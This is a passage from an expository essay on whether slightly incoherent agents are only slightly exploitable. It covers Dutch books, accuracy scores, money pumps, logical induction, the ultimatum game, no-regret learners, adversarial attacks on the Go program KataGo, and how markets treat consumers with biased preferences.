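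This leaves open whether the agent's beliefs improve in other ways, such as becoming more accurate. De Bona and Staffel's *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017) shows that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy, for suitable measures of incoherence and accuracy. One such way is to move straight towards the nearest coherent beliefs.

Konek illustrates this with Joshua, whose degrees of belief in heads and in tails are both 0.2. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between an agent's beliefs and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Joshua starts with a score of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 whichever way the coin lands. If he raises both beliefs together, his inaccuracy and his sure loss fall:

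| Belief in heads and in tails | Brier score, whichever side lands up | Sure loss per $1 of total stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.68 | $0.30 |
| 0.35 | 0.545 | $0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | $0 |

On this route, Joshua doesn't have to choose between accuracy and protection from a bookmaker. But the guarantee doesn't cover every reduction in incoherence, or comparisons between two arbitrary agents.

Suppose Carol believes to degree 0.1 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.6 that it won't, while Dan gives 0.55 and 0.5. Carol's beliefs add up to 0.7 and Dan's to 1.05, so a trader dealing in $1 tickets could take 30 cents from Carol but only 5 cents from Dan. If it rains, Dan's Brier score is 0.45 and Carol's is 1.17. If it stays dry, Dan's is 0.55 and Carol's is 0.17. Dan is much more coherent, but he is more accurate only if it rains.

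Molinari, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, argues that De Bona and Staffel's results don't show that it is generally better for beliefs to be more coherent, because most pairs of agents aren't on the same direct route to coherence. He also proves that if the measure of distance matches the measure of accuracy, an agent's incoherence equals the largest improvement in accuracy that it could have been sure of getting.

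With the Brier score, for example, Carol could have guaranteed an improvement of 0.045 by raising both her beliefs by 0.15, while Dan could have guaranteed an improvement of only 0.00125. Molinari argues that this difference makes Dan's beliefs better only if it is better to miss out on a smaller guaranteed improvement in accuracy. That is plausible, but he doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument for it.

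This result closely resembles the one about money. Both measure how much an agent is sure to give up whatever happens, but not how well it will do in the outcome that actually occurs, which usually matters more.

### Becoming less exploitable and worse off

An agent can reduce its sure loss and make worse decisions as a result. In Konek's example, Joshua knows that the coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. This makes his belief in heads exactly right and his belief in tails far too low. He then has to choose between two options with these payoffs:

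| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 3 | 4 |
| Risky option | −1 | 6 |

At the true chances, the risky option has an expected payoff of 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 6 = 4.6, and the safe option 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8. If Joshua uses his belief in heads to decide, he makes the same calculation and chooses the risky option. Suppose he becomes coherent by changing both beliefs to 0.5. He then values the risky option at 2.5 and the safe one at 3.5, so he chooses the safe one. No one can make a Dutch book against him any more, but his expected payoff has fallen from 4.6 to 3.8.

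The drop depends on which belief Joshua uses. If he used his belief in tails, he would treat heads as having a probability of 0.8 and choose the safe option from the start. Changing that belief to 0.5 wouldn't help, because he chooses the risky option only if his belief in tails is above 2/3. So for this decision, moving both beliefs to 0.5 can make things worse but not better.

Joshua would do better to keep his belief in heads at 0.2 and raise his belief in tails from 0.2 to 0.8. If he raises it only halfway, to 0.5, his sure loss per dollar staked falls from 30 cents to 15. It would fall by the same amount if he instead moved both beliefs halfway to 0.5. Measuring exploitability therefore doesn't show which correction is better.

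Joshua's sure loss does fall to zero, so this example is consistent with the claim that a trader's sure profit rises with incoherence. But a trader who also knows the coin's bias can still make just as much from Joshua on average. When Joshua's beliefs are 0.2 and 0.2, the trader's sure profit on a pair of $1 tickets is 60 cents. When they are 0.5 and 0.5, the trader can sell Joshua a $1 ticket on heads for 50 cents, though it is worth only 20 cents on average, and buy one on tails for 50 cents, though it is worth 80. The trader's average profit is again 60 cents, but it is no longer guaranteed.

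Konek also considers someone who believes in heads to degree 0.2 and in tails to degree 0.794. These beliefs are incoherent, and a trader could use them to make a sure profit of 0.6 cents on a pair of $1 tickets. But they are a better guide to action than 0.5 and 0.5, because in every choice between two bets on this coin they lead to an expected payoff at least as high, and sometimes higher. Konek also points out that a conspiracy theorist and an expert forecaster can both be perfectly coherent, so coherence doesn't guarantee good judgment.

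He therefore proposes measuring the practical value of beliefs by how far the actions based on them fall short of the best available, averaged over the decisions an agent might face. For any incoherent beliefs, some coherent alternative does better by this standard whatever happens. If the measures of accuracy and practical value are similar enough, the agent can also move towards coherence in a way that is sure to improve both. But some standard measures aren't similar enough. Konek shows that for an agent that gives 0.9 to a statement and 0.2 to its negation, there are two popular scoring rules for which no move that is sure to improve one score is also sure to improve the other.

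There is a similar problem for choices. Thorstad, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, describes a buyer who compares cars one feature at a time, in order of importance. The buyer first insists on an automatic transmission and then picks the cheapest car, looking at safety only if two prices are tied. This rule is coherent but silly, because the buyer will give up any amount of safety to save a dollar. A more sensible rule ignores price differences under $1,000 and safety differences of no more than one star. But suppose the buyer applies it to these three automatic cars:

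| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

The buyer chooses A over B because the $400 difference is too small to count and A is safer. For the same reason, the buyer chooses B over C, which is only $800 cheaper. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so the buyer chooses C over A, which completes a cycle.

A dealer who kept offering swaps could exploit a buyer who follows the sensible rule. A buyer who follows the silly rule never gets caught in a cycle, but always picks the cheapest car, which here has one star for safety. Thorstad thinks this trade-off is common in agents with limited time and computing power. Having several ways to make decisions helps them deal with different problems, but these methods may give conflicting answers to similar questions. More complex reasoning also creates new ways to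 be inconsistent. He suggests this is why humans are less coherent than rats.

Whether the buyer should go back to the silly rule depends on how often they will meet such a dealer. Most people buy a car and don't keep trading it. A buyer who faced a professional trader every day would have a much better reason to value consistency.

### Learning can change the ranking

An agent's sure loss can change as it learns. With no stake above $1, the racegoer who updated after seeing the track has a largest sure loss of 20 cents before seeing it. Afterward, the largest sure loss is 50 cents if the track is wet and nothing if it is dry. A trader who measured the racegoer's incoherence before the update therefore wouldn't know how much they could gain after it.

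Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, describes a case in which learning reverses the ranking of two agents. Each agent spreads its belief over the possible biases of a coin. A coherent agent's belief would add up to 1, but the first agent's adds up to infinity and the second's to π. They toss the coin once, and each multiplies its belief in every bias by the probability that a coin with that bias would give that result.

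The second agent's beliefs add up to π/2 whichever way the coin lands. The first agent's beliefs still add up to infinity if the coin lands tails, but if it lands heads they add up to exactly 1, so one coin toss can take that agent from infinitely far from coherence to perfectly coherent.

Babic's objection about luck rests on this reversal. His agents deliberately don't rescale their beliefs after the toss. If they did, any agent whose beliefs had a finite total would become coherent as soon as it learned something. He also sets aside the argument that less incoherent agents are less exposed to Dutch books, though he says he finds it compelling. His objection is therefore about rationality rather than losses, although the racegoer's case shows that luck can change the losses too.

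De Bona and Staffel respond to the problem of learning by judging an agent's plan for updating instead of the beliefs it ends up with. They compare two agents, Jane and Clara, who start with the same incoherent beliefs. In the racetrack case, both believe to degree 0.4 that the track will be dry and Archer will win, to degree 0.4 that it will be dry and Archer will lose, and to degree 0.9 that it will be dry. The first two figures should add up to the third. If they learn that the track is dry, Jane plans to give 0.5 to a win and 0.5 to a loss, while Clara plans to give 0.3 to a win and 0.7 to a loss.

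Both will be coherent if the track is dry, but Clara's plan fits her present beliefs much less well. A trader who knows the plan can exploit the mismatch with three trades before the track is inspected:

1. Sell Clara, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the track is dry and Archer wins.
2. Buy from her, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the track is dry and Archer loses.
3. Sell her, for 36 cents, a ticket that pays 40 cents if the track is dry.

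If the track is wet, all three tickets are worthless and Clara loses 36 cents. If it is dry, she collects 40 cents on the third ticket. The trader then buys the first ticket back for 30 cents and sells the second back to her for 70 cents, so she again loses 36 cents. With the same $1 limit on stakes, no trader could be sure of taking more than 10 cents from Jane, because her plan adds nothing to the incoherence she already had.

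De Bona and Staffel recommend choosing plans that add as little incoherence as possible, a rule they call *tolerant conditionalization*. For coherent agents, it amounts to the usual rule for updating. It keeps an agent's plans from making its sure loss worse than necessary, and the agent doesn't have to fix its existing beliefs first.

### The rate of loss and the amount at risk

Most measures of incoherence give an agent's loss relative to what it stakes or spends. Its total loss also depends on its *exposure*, the amount it trades with people who can exploit it.

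Suppose a trader can take up to 20% of the money one agent trades, but only up to 1% of the money another trades. If the first agent trades $100, it can lose up to $20. If the second trades $10,000, it can lose up to $100. The second agent is 20 times less exploitable per dollar traded but can lose five times as much in total.

A trader deciding which of these two agents to exploit would also consider the cost of finding out how each one chooses. If this costs $30 for either agent, the trader loses $10 by exploiting the first and makes $70 by exploiting the second, so only the more coherent agent is worth exploiting.

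How much an agent stakes may also depend on how coherent it is. An agent that has removed most of its inconsistencies may trust its own prices and trade larger amounts, while one that knows it is bad at probability may refuse to bet. In that case, improving an agent's coherence could increase its total loss even though it reduced the loss per dollar staked. But more coherent agents might also be more careful, checking each offer longer and trading less. Without data on how much agents trade, we can't tell from their rates of loss which will lose the most money.

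### Why counting axioms doesn't work

One might hope to avoid choosing a distance for preferences by counting how many of the vNM axioms an agent satisfies. An agent that satisfies three of the four would be more coherent than one that satisfies two, and presumably harder to exploit.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but can't compare A with C. It violates completeness because of the gap, and transitivity because it doesn't prefer A to C. It can still avoid sure losses by following a policy like Petersen's, since its preferences contain no cycle. Now suppose it fills the gap by preferring C to A. Its preferences over the three options are now complete, so it satisfies one more axiom than before. But they form the same cycle as the coffee drinker's, so a trader can pump it.

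If it had come to prefer A to C instead, its preferences would have been both complete and transitive. Filling the gap raises the number of satisfied axioms either way, but whether it helps depends on how the agent fills it. An agent could also start with no preferences among the three options and then adopt the full cycle. It would gain completeness and lose transitivity, so the count would stay the same, but it would go from having no preferences to exploit to being vulnerable to a money pump.

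Philosophers call the mistake behind this kind of reasoning the *fallacy of approximation*, or the *problem of second best*. Even if meeting all of a set of conditions is best, meeting more of them need not be better than meeting fewer. In *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, Hammerton (2024) notes that philosophers often appeal to this idea and identifies several ways reasoning from approximations can go wrong. With the vNM axioms, the mistake is to assume that each one protects an agent separately. Completeness protects an agent from traders only if the agent has the right preferences, and otherwise it makes the agent easier to exploit.

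### When the graded claim holds

The graded claim does hold in some situations. Suppose two shops buy tickets on a match that can't be drawn. Each ticket pays $1 if the team named on it wins. One shop pays 52 cents for a ticket on either team, and the other pays 55 cents. Each will buy up to 100 tickets on each team from any customer. A customer who sells the full 200 tickets makes a sure profit of $4 from the first shop and $10 from the second, whose prices are further from coherent.

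The claim is true in this case because both shops accept every trade at their posted prices, customers can see those prices without working out what the shops believe, and neither shop changes its prices between the two sales. It also depends on both shops having the same limits on trade, of the kind that matches the Manhattan distance. If customers had to buy a $5 license before selling any tickets, only the second shop would lose money. The more incoherent shop would still lose at least as much as the other, but the loss would no longer be proportional to the error.

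For preferences, the conditions are narrower. If two agents have the same kind of cycle, trade the same goods equally often, and are equally slow to notice what is happening, the one willing to pay more for each swap will lose more. But no general theorem ranks cycles, violations of independence and preferential gaps by how much a trader could extract from them, and an agent with many gaps may lose nothing at all. So the claim that slightly incoherent agents are only slightly exploitable is most reliable for agents that must honor the prices they post, such as bookmakers, and much less reliable for agents that can refuse an offer, remember their earlier trades or change their minds.

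## Whether the exploiter must be more coherent than its victim

To pump the coffee drinker, the trader has to know that the drinker's preferences form a ring and that the drinker will pay a penny for a swap. It needs a two-lump cup and a three-lump cup, though it gets both back by the end of each round. It has to work out which order of swaps the drinker will accept. It also has to keep wanting the money, because if it lost interest after the second swap, it would earn nothing.

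Once someone knows about the cycle, a very short program can meet these demands. It needs only one rule for each cup the customer might be holding and one for stopping when the customer refuses.

A vending machine could run these rules and make a penny a round. It has no preferences over lotteries and no degrees of belief, so neither the vNM axioms nor the axioms of probability apply to it. The person who wrote the rules had to understand one customer's taste in coffee, but could be very inconsistent about everything else.

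A trader that decides for itself does need some consistency. Suppose it has the same circular taste in coffee as the drinker and considers each swap separately. Every swap the drinker likes would leave the trader with a cup it likes less than the one it gave up, so it would refuse the first two swaps, which bring in no money. To run the pump, it has to care more about the penny than about the cups until the round is over. This requires consistency about only one set of trades, which is much less than coherence.

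A trader who profits from the drinker may still lose that profit to someone else. Suppose the trader rents a stall and has circular preferences about where to put it, preferring the door to the window, the window to the wall, and the wall to the door. The landlord charges 2 cents for each full round of moves. After 100 rounds of coffee and 100 rounds of moving, the drinker has lost $1 to the trader and the trader has lost $2 to the landlord, leaving the trader $1 poorer than when it started. If the landlord is also the coffee drinker, each exploits the other, and the drinker comes out ahead only because it charges more.

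### Finding the cycle

If the trader can find out which of any two options the victim prefers, finding a cycle is easy. Suppose the victim has a strict preference between every two options, and its preferences include a long cycle, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ … ≻ A. Compare A with C. If the victim prefers C, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If it prefers A, the trader can drop B to get a shorter cycle. Repeating this always leads to a cycle of three, so a program only has to check groups of three options. With 100 options there are 161,700 of these, which a computer can check almost instantly. Learning the 4,950 preferences between pairs is harder, especially if the victim has no reason to reveal them.

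The Upfront Money Pump also works only if the victim believes that the later offers will follow, so a trader known for failing to make them would earn nothing from it.

An inconsistency in beliefs can be very hard to find. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) discusses an objection Leonard Savage raised in 1967. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory of probability, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage therefore thought some departures from the theory were reasonable.

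Suppose an agent knows π only as far as 3.14159 and sells, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the next digit is 2. The next digit is 2 in every possible outcome, so the agent is certain to lose 90 cents to anyone who buys the ticket. But a customer who also doesn't know the digit can't tell whether the price is too low or too high. The agent is equally incoherent with every customer, but only a customer who has calculated the digit can rely on a profit.

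### Exploitability by a class of traders

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) builds a theory of reasoning around this dependence on what the trader can compute. In it, a reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language such as arithmetic, and revises its prices daily. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A separate process slowly proves theorems and publishes them.

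A *trader* in this theory is a rule that produces buying and selling orders for each day, based on the prices so far. It is *efficiently computable* if the time it needs to produce day n's orders grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every way of labelling sentences true or false that obeys basic logic and agrees with the theorems published so far. The trader *exploits* the reasoner if the value of the trader's holdings, across all days and all such labellings, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

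For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked $4.50 on the nine shares it bought before then. From that day on, it makes 50 cents a day without risk, so its profit grows without limit.

The trader doesn't always need a proof of the sentences it buys. Suppose it buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If the process then proves that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which.

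A reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this criterion. Their construction requires each trader's orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys a share when its price is low and sells when its price is high must do neither at some price in between. The program combines the traders' strategies into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and searches for prices at which this combined trader has nothing to gain.

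The resulting reasoner is incoherent every day, because it lists prices for only finitely many sentences and prices all the others at zero, although infinitely many of those are theorems and should cost $1. Anyone who knows that one of them is a theorem can get a share for free that is sure to pay $1.

To exploit the reasoner in the criterion's sense, though, a trader would have to keep finding such bargains forever. If an efficient rule could generate an endless list of underpriced theorems, a trader could use it to make unlimited profits. The criterion rules this out, so although some of the reasoner's prices are always wrong, it must learn to price the theorems on any list such a rule generates close to $1, often long before the published proofs appear.

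The same reasoning explains why each price eventually settles. Suppose a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at each high, making at least 20 cents each time. The trader wouldn't need to predict when the price would move or have an opinion on whether the sentence was true. It would need only the numbers 40 and 60, which someone could write into its program. The limiting prices that result are fully coherent.

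Even with this protection, a trader can still make a finite profit, which could be large. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their bounds on how quickly the prices improve as poor, and they call the algorithm impractical. The criterion also offers no protection against traders that need more than polynomial time to compute their orders. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, this choice of time limit is not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit on the traders would allow a faster but less capable reasoner.

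So the same prices can be safe from one group of traders and exploitable by another, without any change in how incoherent they are. A trader needs enough computing power to find the error and a rule for acting on it. The trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 has no probabilities, so it is neither coherent nor incoherent.

### Coherent agents that give in to threats

Some coherent agents lose to opponents who act against their own interests. In the *ultimatum game*, two players have to divide a sum of money, say $10. The first proposes a division in whole dollars, and the second accepts or rejects it. If the second rejects it, neither gets anything.

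Suppose both players maximise expected utility, value every dollar equally, and know this about each other. The second player would accept $1 because they prefer it to nothing, so the first player offers $1 and keeps $9.

Now suppose that before the offer, the second player hands the decision to a machine that rejects anything less than $8, and the first player sees this happen. The first player will get nothing if it offers less than $8 and keep $2 if it offers $8, so it offers $8. Rejecting a low offer would cost the second player money too, so without the machine, the first player would have no reason to believe a threat to do so. With the machine, the second player makes $7 more than before, although its preferences are the same.

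The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that he thought of it as a graduate student while reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory, though he hadn't read the book. He then worked for five years on foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he continually saw it confirmed.

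The threat has to be believable. Suppose the first player thinks the machine works with probability q, and that otherwise the second player will accept any offer. Offering $1 then earns the first player 9(1 − q) dollars on average, while offering $8 earns $2. The first player will offer $8 only if 9(1 − q) is less than 2, that is, if q is above 7/9, or about 78%.

The first player could also have protected itself by visibly committing first to offer no more than $1. A machine that rejected such offers would then only have cost the second player a dollar. If both players commit before learning what the other has done, they may both get nothing. The outcome depends on who can commit, in what order, and whether the other side finds out. The vNM axioms don't determine any of this, since both players satisfied them at the start of the game.

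### Opponents that learn by a known rule

An agent can also lose out by learning from experience in a predictable way. Suppose two players play the same game many times, and one of them, the learner, uses a *no-regret* algorithm. The learner's *regret* is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. With a no-regret algorithm, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does. This is a common standard for learning algorithms.

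Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much the other player, the optimizer, could earn. Their benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most the optimizer could earn in a single round by announcing its strategy in advance and letting the learner choose its best reply. Against any no-regret learner, the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to this value on average, provided none of the learner's actions is redundant in a certain sense. To do this, it plays the strategy it would have announced, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best. A no-regret learner can then make other replies only in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero.

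Against some learners, the optimizer can do better still. The following game is based on an example from their paper. The first number in each cell is the optimizer's payoff and the second is the learner's:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value of this game is 0. If the optimizer announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner replies with Middle and the optimizer loses 2. If the optimizer announces Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0, whatever the learner replies.

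Suppose the players meet for 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action that would have earned it the most so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds, and the learner soon settles on Left. By the end of those rounds, Left would have earned the learner 50 points in total, Right 0 and Middle −500. The optimizer then switches to Bottom. Left now loses a point per round, so after 50 rounds its total is back to 0 and the learner switches to Right. Middle would now be the better choice, but its total takes all 500 rounds to get back to 0. The learner therefore stays on Right, and the optimizer earns 2 points a round for the last 450 rounds, about 900 in total.

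The learner finishes with about 0 points. Its regret is also about 0, because playing Middle or Right throughout would have earned 0 and playing Left throughout would have lost 450. It did fine by its own standard, but it could have earned 450 points by playing Middle in the 450 rounds in which it played Right.

Deng and colleagues prove that a similar plan works against every *mean-based* learner, one that rarely plays an action whose record is clearly behind. Many popular no-regret algorithms are of this kind. They also identify three cases in which the optimizer can't beat the Stackelberg value in the long run:

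- The learner has only two actions.
- The payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is the other's loss.
- The learner also has no *swap regret*, meaning that it could not have done much better by replacing every use of one action with another, such as every Right with Middle.

The second case is particularly relevant to money pumps because a trade of money for money is a zero-sum game. In such games, a no-regret learner loses no more on average than it would in equilibrium against a perfect player.

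The optimizer also needs to know a lot about the learner. In the example, it knew the learner's payoffs and how the learner would respond to them. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which the optimizer must find the Stackelberg strategy by playing. The number of rounds it needs grows exponentially with the number of actions if the learner is mean-based, but only polynomially if the learner has no swap regret. So an optimizer can take longest to work out how to play against the learners that are easiest to manipulate.

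The optimizer can do worse against more opponents. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game with two no-regret learners in which the optimizer earns strictly less than the Stackelberg value. The optimizer can guarantee only a weaker benchmark, in which the learners may coordinate their replies.

### Bad players that beat superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, a weak program has beaten a strong one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a second program, the *adversary*, by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position to see what KataGo would do, but could not see the network's internal numbers.

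Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used no search, so that it moved without looking ahead. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary, which found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detected its mistake only one move before the capture.

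KataGo was harder to beat when it searched more, but the adversary still won most games. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It won 82% when KataGo examined a million positions and 72% when it examined ten million, though Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of these two levels. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

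The adversary was bad at Go and lost to human amateurs, yet it could beat KataGo, which could beat any human who played normally. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move, using a variation of the same trick.

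Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to beat an adversary and the adversary then learned to beat it again. The other replaced the type of neural network that KataGo used, in case that was the cause of the blind spot. They trained new adversaries against each:

| Defense | New adversary's win rate | Positions the defender examined per move |
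|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 91% with a new trick; 65% with a ring | 512; 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense, against the final adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense, against an adversary trained separately | 81%; 4% | 512; 4,096 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

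The defenses made attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any attack that stayed the same. But the adversaries could adapt, and most found another way to use a ring. Training KataGo against one variation didn't reliably protect it against the next, although human players can easily learn to defend against all of them.

### Which of these losses come from incoherence

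The coffee drinker's loss to the trader and the stallholder's loss to the landlord both count as exploitation in the narrow sense, because coherent preferences would have prevented them.

The ticket on the digit of π also belongs in the narrow category, because the loss is certain and a coherent price would have prevented it. But it is a borderline case, because the buyer, like the buyer of the oil field, profits from knowing something the seller doesn't. Unlike the oil field's seller, the ticket's seller could in principle have worked out the digit without learning anything new about the world. Logical induction extends the narrow sense to an endless series of trades, and replaces the sure profit on each set of bets with a limit on the trader's risk.

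The ultimatum game is exploitation only in the broad sense, since the player that gave in was coherent from the start and had no better reply once the machine was in place. As Bales points out, an agent that satisfies the axioms can still be exploited in other ways.

The learner's preferences over payoffs need not be inconsistent in this example, and it finished with about what it started with. The optimizer profited because it knew how the learner would use past results. More coherent preferences wouldn't have helped the learner, but an algorithm with no swap regret would have.

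KataGo's losses are harder to classify, because the result of perfect play from any position follows from the rules of Go. By the standard in Savage's example, a program that misjudges a position is therefore incoherent, but so is every player who hasn't solved the game, including the amateurs and the adversary. The adversary won by steering the game towards positions that KataGo played badly, which is exploitation in the broad sense. It didn't offer KataGo a set of bets that guaranteed a loss. Wang and colleagues describe their results as evidence of KataGo's "exploitability", by which they mean how much better the best possible opponent would do against KataGo than against perfect play.

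## Whether human markets punish incoherent agents

People often violate the axioms, and they trade every day with sellers who want their money. If less coherent agents generally lose more, human markets should show it.

### Competition between exploiters

The cost of a mistake depends partly on how many sellers there are. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines someone who thinks eating an apple will save their life and would therefore pay $10 million for one. In a competitive market, this person pays the same price as everyone else. But if they think only one farmer's apples will save them, and the farmer knows this, the farmer can charge them $10 million.

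Laibson applies the same idea to a consumer whose preferences change over time. The consumer has 3 units of food for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3, and each extra unit on a given day matters less than the one before. They are *present-biased*, meaning they always give the current day full weight and every later day half weight. On day 1 they want equal amounts on days 2 and 3, because both are in the future, but on day 2 they want twice as much that day as on day 3. They don't foresee this change.

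Suppose there is only one trader, who can exchange food on one day for food on another at no cost. On each day the trader makes the most profitable offer that the consumer will accept:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| One trader, after the first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| One trader, after the second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |
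| Competing traders, after the first trade | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Competing traders, after the second trade | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

With one trader, the consumer ends up with less food on every day, and the trader keeps a third of a unit. A consumer who foresaw the second trade would have lost nothing, even to a monopolist. With several traders, rivals can undercut one another by keeping slightly less for themselves, until they exchange food one for one. The consumer still changes their mind on day 2, but ends up with the same food they started with.

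Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general version of this result. In a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. Laibson and Yariv call such a series a Dutch book, though it is really a money pump. The main reason for the result is that every trade at fixed market prices exchanges things of equal value. A consumer could therefore end up with less of everything only by throwing something away, which people who want more food don't normally do.

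*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) sets out the theorem's conditions. Consumers must know current and future prices, and their preferences must be *time-separable*, so that what they eat on one day doesn't affect how much they value food on another. Without the second condition, a consumer may have a reason to throw food away. In a counterexample by Laibson and Yariv, the consumer cares on day 1 only about how much they will eat on day 3, but on day 2 they save less for day 3 if they are richer. For example, they might eat everything on day 2 if they had one unit left, but save everything for day 3 if they had only half a unit. A consumer who foresees this will throw away half a unit on day 1. Foresight causes this loss, and no trader gains from it.

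Preferences that aren't time-separable don't always lead to waste. Selden and Wei prove that the market also protects some consumers whose tastes change but who buy what a person with constant tastes would buy.

Even when competition protects consumers from exploiters, they can still harm themselves through their own trades. Suppose the present-biased consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units instead. Trading one for one, they again end up with 3, 2 and 1. They haven't been pumped, since they have more food on day 1 and the same total. But the final plan is worse than the original by their preferences on each of the three days. Long contracts can reduce this kind of harm. In the model of Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), present-biased consumers have smooth consumption in every period but the last, so the loss from present bias disappears as the contract gets longer.

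The trades in these examples are also free. If every café swapped cups at no charge, the coffee drinker could go round the cycle repeatedly without losing money. But if each swap cost the café a penny in washing up, the drinker would pay that penny each time, even in a perfectly competitive market where no café profits. Yariv and Laibson (2004) include such costs in an earlier version of the theorem and find that money pumps are then plausible only when people mispredict their own behaviour.

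### Exploitation that survives competition

Other mistakes remain profitable to exploit in a market. *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) studies people who decide whether to buy a lottery ticket by asking one previous buyer how it turned out, and who buy it if that person did well.

Suppose a $10 ticket pays $11 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. It is worth $8.80 on average, so buyers lose an average of $1.20. But if people each ask one earlier buyer and buy when that person made a profit, 80% of them will buy. Only 60% would buy a rival $10 ticket that pays $20 with probability 0.6, even though it is worth $12 on average. Competition doesn't drive out the bad ticket, because customers judge tickets by how often they win.

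Rubinstein and Spiegler show that the same exploitation can happen over time in a market when people speculate on an asset with no intrinsic value. People buy it because an earlier buyer made money on it. Whoever holds it when others stop buying is left with something worthless.

The two results are compatible because they assume different kinds of mistake. Laibson and Yariv's consumers may be wrong about what they will want tomorrow, but they correctly predict future prices. Rubinstein and Spiegler's buyers are wrong about what their purchase will bring them, so they can't recognise a rival's better offer. Their loss is also exploitation only in the broad sense, since the buyer of a bad ticket usually wins.

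Hidden fees work in a similar way. Laibson describes a model, from his work with Xavier Gabaix, of banks that compete for customers but charge fees that some of them don't foresee. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year to run. Half the customers pay $90 a year in unexpected fees, and the other half avoid the fees with effort that they value at $20. Competition forces the bank to break even, so it charges $55 to open an account and makes up the other $45 from fees. An honest bank would charge $100 and no fees:

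| Total yearly cost to the customer | Bank with hidden fees | Honest bank |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't foresee the fees | $145 | $100 |
| Avoids the fees | $75 | $100 |

If the honest bank ran advertisements explaining its rival's fees, the customers it educated would stay with the rival and avoid the fees. So neither bank has a reason to educate customers. The bank with the fees makes no profit, because customers who avoid the fees gain what the others lose.

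The economist Köszegi and a co-author explain why competition nevertheless limits the damage. Firms value customers whose misperceptions they can exploit, so they compete for these customers with attractive offers. In the banking example, the customer who pays $90 in fees gets half of that back through the low opening price.

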